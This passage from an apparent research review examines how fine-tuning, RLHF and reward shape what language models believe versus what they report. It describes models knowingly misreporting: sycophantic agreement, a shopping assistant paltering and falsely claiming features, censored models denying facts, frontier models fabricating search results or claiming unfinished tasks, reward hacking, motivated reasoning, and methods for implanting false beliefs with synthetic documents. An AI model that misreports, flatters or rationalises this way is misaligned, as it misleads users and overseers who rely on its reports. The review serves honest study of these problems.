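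This result makes it unlikely that every gap between what a model represents and what it says will spread into general dishonesty. It may not contradict the experiments on single facts, though. Writing style gives a model only weak evidence of an author's gender, and 74% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from chance. With 34 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 90%. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose facts their model held firmly, and in their experiments mild errors also did little harm. Misalignment may appear only when training contradicts a confident belief.

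### Between acting a part and changing a worldview

Some training has effects that don't clearly count as either misreporting or belief. When Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned models on in-character answers, the models took on the characters' identities but rarely stood by the characters' mistaken beliefs. For a more intensive form of character training, the researchers wrote a short description of each character's voice and outlook and had another model generate matching answers. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to prefer these answers to its own and fine-tuned it on reflective descriptions of itself as the character.

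They compared both methods with emergent misalignment, which they produced by training the same model on bad medical advice. The probe shift in the table is on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

| Training | Probe shift toward "true" | Stands by false claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim in a related question |
|---|---|---|---|
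| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Intensive character training produced about as much behavioral commitment as emergent misalignment did, but it moved the model's activations less than half as far. The trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The same method shifted the probe less, by 0.09, on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

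The result for bad medical advice and the findings on single facts may be compatible, because the studies measured different statements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, who found the most misalignment where a model still believed the truth, tested the fact they had trained the model to deny. Sturgeon and colleagues found that misaligned models had moved toward treating falsehoods as true, but the shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, which are far removed from medical advice. On neutral statements, the shift was close to zero. A model could keep its belief about the subject it was trained on while its views on other subjects change.

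The difference may also come from the probe. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice substantially changed the direction that separates true from false in the model's activations, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model. Jayabahu found that refitting can be misleading. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, with the same weights and the same prompt, a refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080, while a probe carried over from another prompt had 0.986. Sturgeon and colleagues also used the original model's probe and found a shift at least as large for emergent misalignment, so refitting is unlikely to have caused this particular result.

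### Coherence, volume and conflict

The studies differ in models, methods and measures, so no single comparison isolates what turns a false statement into a belief. Still, a falsehood was generally more likely to become a belief if it was part of a coherent account, if the training included a lot of varied text about it, and if it conflicted little with what the model had already learned.

The clearest evidence on coherence comes from a set of deliberately poor documents. Slocum and colleagues started with documents that contradicted the invented world, supported the claim only vaguely and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had a model fix one kind of problem at a time. Removing the contradictions strengthened belief substantially, and so did stating the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. It made no difference whether the documents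 cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, but replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests.

A likely reason is that fine-tuning adjusts the weights to predict the text, whether or not the text looks trustworthy. Documents that assert the same claim change the weights in a consistent direction, while the changes from contradictory documents partly cancel out. A placeholder makes a document look fake without changing what it implies about cakes. The two versions in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiment also differ in coherence, since a story provides consequences that fit the claim and an instruction to give false answers does not.

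The amount of training text also matters. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and obvious errors needed more. Repetition alone didn't produce deep belief, however. When the researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents, generating them from a wider variety of prompts made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved results on tests of whether the model used the claim elsewhere.

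In this case, capability pressure favors the falsehood. If recipes, oven manuals and bakery budgets all assume 450 °F, a model that still relies on 350 °F will predict each of them a little worse. Paraphrases of a single statement create no such pressure, because the model only has to learn what to say when the subject comes up. Training on fake reviews, network guides and repair notes is therefore more likely to make the shopping assistant believe that the phone supports 5G than training on thousands of copies of the same sales answer.

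Implanting a false belief doesn't seem to require a large adapter. A rank-1 adapter did much worse than the usual rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents, but it implanted strong beliefs after ten. Nor does it always require a large volume of text. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues built each of their single-fact datasets from 120 questions, and the story version moved most models to the false side of the probe. But they did not test whether those models would defend the claim or use it in other tasks, so the belief may have been shallower than the probe readings suggest.

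Training is less likely to make a model believe a claim that conflicts with what it already knows. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims and found that the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions before document training explained about 60% of the variation in the training's success on most measures. Asking the model how plausible a claim was predicted success less well. In *Deluding AIs*, a short and openly speculative talk, Evans suggests that a model could recognize an implanted falsehood by noticing that the claim contradicts what it learned in pretraining or that the documents come from a dubious source. He expects models to have trouble with contradictions that take more than two steps to work out, unless they can reason in writing.

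Conflict can also limit an implanted belief's later effects, even if the model passes every behavioral test of belief depth. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for example by ending a program before its tests can run. The model then described reward hacking favorably, applied that view in related tasks and defended it in debate.

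The researchers then taught the model to hack, using coding problems with incorrect tests. If it regarded hacking as acceptable, learning to do it shouldn't have made it behave badly elsewhere. But its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had learned to hack without reading the documents. Telling the model in the training prompts that hacking was acceptable did prevent the bad behavior from spreading.

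Document training worked better when it didn't have to overcome an existing association. When the documents instead linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances, models that later learned to hack adopted those stances. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can reliably add a new association but has difficulty replacing an old one, such as the link between hacking and bad behavior. Their experiment concerned a judgment about what is acceptable, so training on a plain fact about a phone might have different results. But the experiment shows that a model can state a belief, defend it and act on it in tests while an older association still affects what it learns next.

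## What training on human approval does to belief

RLHF can teach a model a falsehood that nobody wanted if raters score the false answer above the true one, whereas in fine-tuning on false text, somebody chose the falsehood.

### How approval comes to reward a falsehood

Raters may reward a false answer because they can't check it. Suppose a customer gives 5 points for "yes, this phone supports 5G" if he believes it, 2 points for an honest "no", and 1 point for a "yes" that he catches as false. If he catches a false "yes" with probability *d*, it earns on average

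5(1 − *d*) + *d* = 5 − 4*d*

points, which beats the honest answer whenever *d* is below 0.75. When the phone does support 5G, "yes" earns the full 5 points. So if customers miss more than a quarter of the false answers, the assistant scores best by always saying "yes", and it can do this without knowing anything about phones. These ratings don't require a false belief about 5G, but they don't protect the true one either.

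The incentive changes if customers can check some features. They can see how big a screen is, so the best-rated assistant tells the truth about screen size but says "yes" whenever they ask about 5G. To do this, it needs accurate information about screen sizes and about which features customers can check.

Raters may also prefer agreement. If a customer says he thinks the phone supports 5G, and he dislikes being corrected, he will give the highest rating to an answer that agrees with him. If he hasn't given an opinion, the truth is often the best guess at what he thinks, because people are right about most everyday facts. Ratings like these can keep the truth useful in general while rewarding the model for departing from it when a user has revealed a mistaken opinion.

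In 2023, Hofstätter and colleagues deliberately used a flawed rater, a judge model they had trained on flipped labels for fruit questions. They chose fruit partly because models learn mostly true things about it in pretraining. Larger models were better at limiting their false answers to fruit. When every training question was about fruit, the models learned to answer other questions falsely too.

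The models gave fewer false answers when the prompt began with just two correctly answered questions on other subjects. A Llama-2-7B model trained only on questions about fruit went from answering 15% of test questions truthfully to 48%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 13% to 27%. Two examples can't teach a model the answers to thousands of questions, so the models must still have been able to find them. However, every question came with a passage to answer it from. The models could still find the truth in the passage, but this doesn't show what they would have relied on without it.

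### A shopping assistant trained on satisfaction

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues used raters who couldn't check the assistant's claims. In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer wants a certain feature and sees three products and their prices. Only the assistant sees a table of the products' features. The researchers made three versions of each scenario, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it in the table. They focused on the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to find the feature there, which gives the assistant the most reason to claim that the product has it.

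The study compared Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. A stronger language model classified what each reply claimed about the feature. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B as percentages of replies.

| Product data | Claims feature, before | Uncertain, before | Denies feature, before | Claims feature, after | Uncertain, after | Denies feature, after |
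|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it | 87.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 97.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| No entry | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.8 | 84.5 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Lacks it | 11.8 | 26.3 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 25.8 |

The researchers summarized the link between data and claims with Cramér's V, a measure of association between two sets of categories:

*V* = √(*χ*² / (*n*(*k* − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of replies and *k* is the number of categories, which is 3 for both the data and the claims. To get *χ*², one takes the difference between the actual number of replies in each cell and the number expected if the claims were unrelated to the data, squares it, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results for all the cells. *V* is 0 if the claims are unrelated to the data, and 1 if each kind of data always produces its own kind of claim.

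Before RLHF, the model claimed the product had the feature in 40% of all replies, but in only 12% of those where the product lacked it. After RLHF, these figures rose to 83% and 68%, so the product data made less difference to what the model claimed. Across the whole table, *V* fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

### Indifference or confusion

The model's claims would also have become less closely related to the product data if RLHF had damaged its ability to read the data, so a fall in *V* doesn't show what the model believes. Liang and colleagues therefore compared its claims with the probabilities it gave, in a multiple-choice question, for whether the product had the feature. Their index of indifference, which is high when claims have little to do with beliefs, rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1.

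The index would have stayed low if the model had believed its own sales claims. The researchers conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

The index alone can't establish this, because it would also have risen if RLHF had turned the model's beliefs into noise. Those beliefs would then have had little to do with its claims. A direct test would compare the multiple-choice answers with the product data before and after training, but the researchers base their argument on comparing those answers with the claims.

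The table of claims shows that after RLHF, the model still denied that a product had the feature in 26% of cases where the product lacked it, compared with 6% where there was no entry and 1% where the product had it. A model that could no longer read the data wouldn't produce this pattern, so confusion can't be the whole explanation. The pattern also shows that the model wasn't completely indifferent to the truth.

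The model also did more paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Paltering became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked, and its estimated harm to customers nearly doubled. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. The trained model recommended the cheapest one as an option that "may meet your requirement", praised its other features, and left out that the data did not specify whether it had the filter. A model that had mixed up the facts would be unlikely to leave out just the inconvenient ones, but a habit of mentioning only attractive features could produce the same reply.

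A more basic limitation of the experiment as a test of belief is that the facts were in the prompt and changed between scenarios, so there was no single falsehood for the model to absorb into its weights. To believe a false claim, it would have had to misread a table it had just processed. The results are good evidence that customer approval can teach a rule such as "say yes", but much weaker evidence about how approval affects a model's belief in facts it learned in pretraining.

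### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Research on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, tests knowledge that models gained in pretraining. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether models that agree with a mistaken user miss the mistake or notice it and agree anyway.

Pandey studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In some prompts, a user gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. In others, the model had to judge whether a standalone statement about a different fact was true. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their average output differed between right and wrong answers. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, where about one would be expected by chance. Across twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion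 parameters, the tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads.

Pandey then set the output of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, out of 208, to zero. The model then agreed with mistaken users 81% of the time, up from 28%. Its accuracy at judging isolated statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. So a model can lose most of its resistance to mistaken users and still judge facts as well as before.

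This shows that a model's agreement can differ from its factual judgment when someone interferes with the model, but not that the two differed in the 28% of cases where the intact model agreed. Pandey's averages combine prompts where the model gave in with prompts where it held firm, and the signal that a claim is wrong could come mainly from the second group.

Qwen3-8B is more informative here because it agreed with the mistaken user on every held-out prompt. Pandey fitted a probe to separate the model's activations when the user was wrong from those when the user was right. The same probe also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. The model's activations therefore distinguished users' errors from correct claims, even though the model agreed with the errors.

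Other results for Qwen3-8B fit Pandey's account less well. Silencing the shared heads lowered Qwen's rate of agreement with mistaken users by 61 percentage points but raised Gemma's. Qwen's accuracy on isolated statements was 50% both before and after the heads were silenced, about what guessing would give. If Qwen doesn't use the information even when a neutral question calls for it, the information is present in its activations but is hardly a belief in the operational sense.

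Pandey also looked at what happens when developers train sycophancy away. Meta built Llama-3.3-70B from the same pretrained weights as Llama-3.1-70B but updated the post-training, and sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%. Of the top 72 heads for each task, 57 were shared in the older model and 51 in the newer one. When Pandey removed the direction associated with sycophancy prompts from the activations, agreement rose by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one. Pandey concludes that the new training masked the mechanism without removing it. However, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on sycophancy in either model. Pandey's explanation is that other parts of such a large model can perform the same function.

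That training made the model more honest, so there was no reason to expect it to damage the model's knowledge. Zephyr-7B is a better test of approval, since it was made by training Mistral-7B on preferences between answers. Sycophancy rose 3.6-fold, but the correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.848. This fits the evidence that post-training largely preserves the truth direction, and suggests that preference training can make a model more agreeable without dismantling the components that respond to errors.

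The paper has only one author, and other research supports it only in part. According to Pandey, a 2026 study by Keyu Wang and colleagues found that the user's opinion overrides the answer in the late layers of seven models with around 7 billion parameters. But Genadi and colleagues reported only limited overlap between the directions for sycophancy and truth that same year. Ying and colleagues had found that truth probes did little better than chance on sycophantic answers in chat models.

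Pandey argues that ordinary probes pick up features specific to the task they were fitted on, and that simple differences between averages reveal the shared signal. Pandey reports an AUROC of 0.83 for this signal on Gemma-2-2B, but the paper's appendix describes the probe behind that figure as an ordinary one fitted to the full activations. The probe was also trained on sycophancy and tested on plain statements, the reverse of Ying and colleagues' test, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

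Models that reason in writing may not hold on to the right answer. Duszenko (2026) found in *Sycophantic Anchors* that such models could initially favor the correct answer but drift toward the user's as they reasoned.

### Falsehoods that a government approves

Approval can also come from a government. Chinese developers train their models to censor politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models still know what they deny. They asked Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 90 questions on such topics and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1 mini.

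The researchers tried several ways of getting truthful answers without supplying any of the facts:

- They skipped the usual chat format and had the model continue a written transcript, in which a "Chinese AI" had evaded the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it.
- They filled the prompt with 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects.

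After the fine-tuning, ten answers per question from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking contained 73% of the facts, up from 26%. The training data was unrelated to the censored topics, so the model must already have had this information. The other two methods also made much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, more truthful. No method eliminated all false answers.

Results from the transcript method suggest that models state the falsehoods largely as part of playing the assistant. When a model played the "Unbiased AI" instead, it often stated the facts, and it sometimes added the official version as an example of what a censored model would say. This resembles a shopping assistant that misstates the facts only when it recognizes a customer.

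The models could also recognize their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a censored model one of its own answers but attributed it to another model, it judged the answer almost as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini did. A probe of the smaller model's activations, trained on unrelated statements, performed about as well. The models' other answers, their judgments and their activations all suggest that the models misreport knowingly, and together these are stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

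But the choice of questions favored this result. The researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B usually answered inaccurately, and preferred those it sometimes answered truthfully over those it always refused, which selects for knowledge that survived training. The 27% of facts that the fine-tuned model didn't reveal could include some that censorship training erased, some the model never learned and some it still withholds.

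Testing finished models also can't show how they came to be censored. Developers could have used ratings, example answers or both, so the results may not apply to training on human approval. The censorship may not have been very robust, since fine-tuning on an ordinary set of chat examples also made the answers more truthful.

### When the model had no firm belief to begin with

The main objection to this evidence is that it all comes from facts that are easy to check and that models either learned firmly in pretraining or had in their context. To show that a model is knowingly misreporting, researchers first have to establish that it knows the truth. Duszenko, for instance, kept only questions that a model answered correctly more than half the time when no user was pressing it. If approval training had made the model believe a false answer, this step would have removed the question from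 the study. The experiments can therefore show that models knowingly misreport, but not how often training produces this instead of a false belief.

Many claims that people approve or disapprove of are not settled during pretraining. When an assistant tells a client that its market analysis is thorough, the assistant has to form a judgment about that particular analysis, and approval training may influence that judgment as well as what the assistant says about it. In the two-parameter model of fine-tuning, an assistant that started with no belief ended up on the false side, while one that started with the true belief ended up halfway between true and false.

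The shopping experiment gives weak evidence about what happens when the model doesn't know the truth. False reassurance rose from 21% to 85% of replies where the product data had no entry for the feature, and from 12% to 68% where the data ruled it out. The odds of claiming that the product had the feature rose about 21-fold in the first case and 16-fold in the second. With no entry, the model had no specific truth to hide. It could have made up the claim without believing it, or treated the product as probably having the feature. The multiple-choice question allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model couldn't answer that it didn't know.

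Pandey's results on opinions support the same conclusion. When users asked models to agree with contested claims that had no factual answer, such as that pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads were active. But the direction they wrote to the activations was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors, and silencing the heads had small and inconsistent effects. So when a user asks a model to agree that a mediocre poem is good, the model may have no signal like the one that marks a wrong trivia answer.

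Some reports describe frontier models making false claims about their own work. Casademunt and colleagues cite a November 2025 system card, Anthropic's published account of its tests of a model. In their summary, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 made up a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't verify. They also cite a 2025 investigation that found OpenAI's o3 claimed to have finished tasks it hadn't done.

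Knowing that a user can't verify a report is different from representing the report as false, although the two would naturally go together. Whether a search took place is also a simpler question than whether it was thorough, because it can be answered from the record of the model's actions, much as the shopping assistant's case could be settled from the product table. Thoroughness is a matter of judgment, so these cases don't fully answer the objection.

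Other training could still keep the judgment accurate. A coding assistant scored on whether its programs pass tests it can't see does better if it can tell working code from broken code. This training pushes it to judge its own code accurately, even if users reward it for sounding confident. An assistant that writes market analyses may face no such test, because the same people rate both its confidence and its analysis.

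Hiding who wrote a piece of work could help show whether a model believes its own false claims. When Casademunt and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last answer contained inaccurate or biased statements, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. But it was good at judging its answers when they appeared to be someone else's. If an assistant praises its own analysis but finds the flaws when the analysis carries another name, it can still see the flaws and is misreporting its judgment. If it praises the analysis both times, training on approval may have changed its judgment, or it may never have been able to see the flaws.

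## When reward reaches the reasoning that forms beliefs

Training on approval may change how a model judges its own market analysis as well as what it says about the analysis. People have a similar problem with motivated reasoning, in which they work toward a conclusion they would like to reach instead of reasoning from the evidence. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander explains this with an example about lions, an idea he credits to a dialogue between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who both write about AI risk.

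Alexander argues that the parts of the brain that choose behavior learn from reward, while the parts that perceive must learn in some other way. Suppose a man travels to a region full of lions and a lion mauls him. The part of his brain that came up with the trip should have less influence in future, and learning from reward achieves this by reducing the influence of plans that turn out worse than expected. Now suppose he sees a lion in time to run away. Seeing it is still unpleasant, so if his visual system learned from reward in the same way, it would learn not to recognize lions, and a lion would then eat him.

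The obvious alternative to reward is prediction error, the gap between what a system predicted and what happened. If the visual system predicts an empty field and a lion appears, the error is large no matter how unwelcome the lion is. This suggests that beliefs stay accurate when prediction error corrects them, but drift toward whatever earns reward when reward shapes them.

Reward doesn't always cause drift. If it depends on the truth, it protects the belief, which is the point of the capability argument. The lion example works because the man feels distress at once but can't learn from being eaten. Similarly, a shopping assistant is rated right after it answers, before the customer gets home and finds that the phone won't connect to 5G. Learning from prediction error doesn't guarantee true beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues' models came to believe that cakes bake at 450 °F by learning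 to predict documents that assumed it.

Many human beliefs seem to fall between these extremes. Someone who suspects he is behind on his taxes may dread opening his budgeting program, so he doesn't open it and his finances get worse. Alexander speculates that thinking about taxes runs partly on brain circuits that learn from reward. If all of it did, people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, and no letter from the tax office would convince them otherwise. If only 5% of it did, reward could still teach people not to check.

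A reader quoted in Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, disputes this division of the brain. He thinks the brain learns something like a contour map of how valuable different situations are, then acts by moving uphill. If so, even the estimates of value come from prediction, and the brain doesn't divide simply into parts that learn from reward and parts that don't. The important question about a particular belief is which signal corrects it when it is wrong.

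### Searching for thoughts that seem good

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an everyday example in *Why Motivated Reasoning?*. It is 10 pm, he has been playing a computer game all evening, and he knows he should go to bed. He tells himself that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that another half hour won't hurt. He has nobody else to convince, so he doubts the standard theory that people reason this way because it helps them negotiate with others. He suggests instead that the brain has an old planner that looks for whatever will feel good soon, and a newer one that plans further ahead. In his account, the old planner acts on the newer one as it does on the rest of the world, trying out thoughts until one of them keeps him playing.

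Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argues in a comment on the post that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation, just as nobody needs to explain why humans can't fly. He describes thinking as a search for thoughts that seem good. This search is generally very effective, but when a possibility is unpleasant, it naturally leads to not thinking about that possibility. Byrnes sees no elegant way to avoid this without a different algorithm, which may not exist. Anxiety helps only partly, by forcing people to attend to a problem.

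In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes uses "valence" to mean how good or bad a thought seems to the brain. When someone lying in bed thinks "I'm going to get up", the thought stays if its valence is positive and gives way to another if it is negative. This doesn't require the brain to predict badly. Its world model can predict getting up and staying in bed equally well, while valence affects which one the person keeps thinking about.

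A shopping assistant that reasons in writing could go wrong in the same way. It could note that the phone is recent, that most recent phones support 5G and that the customer wants a clear answer, then say "yes" without recalling the specifications. Each of those observations could be true. The result resembles paltering, except that the model selects facts misleadingly before it reaches its conclusion.

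Byrnes also describes a more direct effect in *Valence & Beliefs*. The brain groups similar things into concepts, and he argues that it does this partly by how people feel about them. This makes it hard to think about something separately from whether one likes it. He expects future AI systems to have motivated reasoning too, though he says it may not matter much.

Another commenter on Wentworth's post points out that reality rarely corrects the brain's estimate of how good a thought is, especially on complex questions. A belief about politics may never be tested, unlike a belief about a lion, which is tested within seconds. The assistant's opinion of its market analysis is more like the belief about politics.

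### Assuming success

The mathematics of planning contains a precise version of wishful thinking. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, describes agents that plan by assuming they will succeed and inferring what they must have done. Each step has a variable *O*, which equals 1 if the step goes well. Its probability rises exponentially with the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*:

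*p*(*O* = 1 | *s*, *a*) ∝ exp(*r*(*s*, *a*))

The agent assumes that *O* = 1 at every step and calculates which actions are then most probable. If each action has only one possible result, the most probable plan is the one with the highest reward.

The method goes wrong when results depend on chance. The value of an action then becomes

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + log E[exp(*V*(*s*′))]

where *V*(*s*′) is the value of the next state and E is the average over the possible next states. The exponential gives the best outcome far more weight than its probability justifies. Suppose a gamble pays a reward of 10 with probability 1% and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected reward is 0.1, but the formula gives

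log(0.01 · *e*¹⁰ + 0.99 · *e*⁰) = log(221.3) ≈ 5.4

The agent's estimate of its chances changes too. By Bayes' rule, the probability of winning, given success, is

0.01 · *e*¹⁰ / (0.01 · *e*¹⁰ + 0.99) ≈ 0.996

so an agent that plans this way acts as if it had a 99.6% chance of winning. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can influence the environment as well as its own actions, at a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. It therefore takes risks that no sensible agent would take.

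How far the estimate moves depends on the size of the reward and on the true probability. Reasoning that assumes success multiplies the estimated odds of winning by *e* raised to the size of the reward.

| True chance of winning | Inferred chance, prize of 1 | Inferred chance, prize of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.003% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.2% |

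In Levine's formula, a reward large enough to make a 1% chance look nearly certain still leaves a one-in-a-million chance looking remote. If reward acts on a language model's beliefs in a similar way, it should distort open questions much more than facts the model holds firmly. Slocum and colleagues found a comparable pattern with documents, which implanted plausible falsehoods more easily than obvious ones. But applying the formula to a model's beliefs is only an analogy, since it concerns future outcomes and not settled facts about a phone.

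### Holding the world fixed

Levine's correction is to hold the dynamics fixed, meaning the probabilities of what happens after each action. The agent may change only its policy. The value of an action becomes

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + E[*V*(*s*′)]

which uses the ordinary average, so the gamble is worth 0.1 again. Suppose the agent can instead take a certain reward of 3. In Levine's framework, it chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(*Q*). The optimistic agent gambles 92% of the time and the corrected agent 5%.

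One commenter on Wentworth's post suggests the human brain plans roughly this way but sometimes mislabels what it controls. When Wentworth considers staying up, his brain should adjust only the probability that he stays up. If it also adjusts the probability that he will be tired the next day, he can conclude that he will keep playing and feel fine.

The correction requires keeping what the agent knows about the world separate from how it chooses. Designers can do this if the agent has a distinct world model, by training that model only on prediction error and letting reward change only the policy. A language model trained end to end has no such separation. The same weights hold information about phones and produce the sales answer, so an update that reinforces the answer can also change the information. In the two-parameter model of fine-tuning, the update likewise changed both the belief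 and the override.

When reward reaches the reasoning that forms an agent's beliefs, it doesn't automatically make the agent optimistic. If the agent takes a gamble with a 1% chance of success, it gets nothing 99 times out of 100, and the updates will tend to make it gamble less. Reward distorts a belief only when the false belief leads to rewarded behavior, such as telling a customer "yes". With value equivalence, by contrast, an agent can be wrong about a fact simply because no task uses it.

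Filtering training data can come closer to Levine's optimistic inference. Suppose the assistant suggests a repair that works for 1% of customers, and only those customers rate the conversation five stars. If the developers fine-tune the model on both sides of the five-star conversations, it will learn to predict that the repair nearly always works. They can avoid teaching this directly by training only on the assistant's words, which is roughly Levine's correction. But the model uses the same weights for both sides of the conversation. It still learns to say "this will fix it", and that update may change what it represents about the repair.

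### Rewarded conclusions in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read this text to see whether reward on the answer also changes the reasoning that leads to it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others suitable advice, even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement.

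Williams and colleagues then let a model from this setting reason in a scratchpad that users couldn't see. They had not used written reasoning in training, yet the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the prompt said about the user. It almost never led the model to abandon that reply. They named this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but they described it from examples and did not measure how common it was.

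Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied it more systematically, with a model that reasoned during training as well. They fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each to do one of five things: comply with harmful requests, prefer safe bets, prefer risky bets, prefer immediate payoffs or prefer delayed ones. The model wrote 16 responses to each training question, and the researchers used the highest-scoring as a good example and the lowest-scoring as a bad one. They repeated this for ten rounds, with the model writing new responses each time. Apart from a small penalty for wrong formatting, the scores were meant to reward only the answer and put no direct pressure on the reasoning.

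The researchers then tested each model with a constitution, a set of principles in the prompt, that opposed its training. For example, a model that had learned to prefer immediate payoffs was told to follow principles that favored long-term benefit. All five models followed their constitutions less as training went on, and they increasingly misread or played down the principles in their reasoning. In one response, a model chose the immediate payoff partly because "I may not even need it in a year". Another model, trained to comply with harmful requests, argued that writing a racist essay would make people angry and so help combat racism.

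To measure this, Howe and Carroll gave another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the constitution, the question and the reasoning. It scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), looking for signs of motivated reasoning such as logical jumps and vague statements. One of the researchers separately scored 50 responses, matching the model's score exactly in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46. The average score rose over training in all five settings, and fully genuine reasoning declined at about the same rate as obedience to the constitution.

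The test prompts may have encouraged this, because in four of the settings the researchers asked the model for the answer it believed was correct before asking it to work through the principles. When they simply told the models to follow the constitution, the models complied more often, though in most settings compliance still fell over training and motivated reasoning still increased. The researchers also tested only one base model and ran each experiment once.

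### Whether the reasoning persuades the model

A model may convince itself of a falsehood as it writes its reasoning. It would then rely on that conclusion when it answers, so it would have internalized the falsehood at least for that conversation. Alternatively, it may have settled on the rewarded answer at the start and written the reasoning to justify it. The reasoning is then part of the report, and if the model still represents the truth, the whole response is a knowing misreport.

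The scores measure only the quality of the written argument, so they can't distinguish these cases. Howe and Carroll make the same point by separating motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A model could sincerely believe its own distorted argument.

Some evidence shows that such reasoning is at least persuasive. Howe and Carroll asked the original Llama 3 8B Instruct to check whether the trained models' answers followed the constitution. As training went on, there were more cases where it flagged a violation when shown the answer alone but approved the same answer when shown the reasoning too. The trained models had started from the same weights, so their reasoning could mislead the model as it was before training. It misled the stronger Gemini model in at most 2 of about 60 cases.

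However, a reader who accepts an argument, unlike the model that produced it, hasn't been trained to reach its conclusion. A better test would show the trained model each answer with and without the reasoning. If the model condemned the answer alone but approved it with the reasoning, the reasoning would be part of what persuaded it. If it approved the answer either way, training would have changed its judgment more generally.

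Duszenko found that some models initially favor the correct answer and drift toward the user's as they reason, which also fits self-persuasion. In those cases, the answer does not seem to have been fixed when the model began to write, so an early bad argument can affect everything the model writes after it.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for evidence that models settle on an answer before they reason. They gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a label in the prompt's formatting. They counted a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, and they studied only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint.

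They then trained probes on the models' activations from before the reasoning began. The probes predicted which responses would be motivated with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. These early probes did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which had read the complete reasoning, at telling motivated responses from those where the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Probes on activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

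A second kind of probe predicted which answer the hint had favored. On one set of questions with an expert's hint, the probe's accuracy for Qwen-3-8B was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to about the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hinted answer as it approaches its conclusion. This would make sense if much of the reasoning in between had little effect on the choice.

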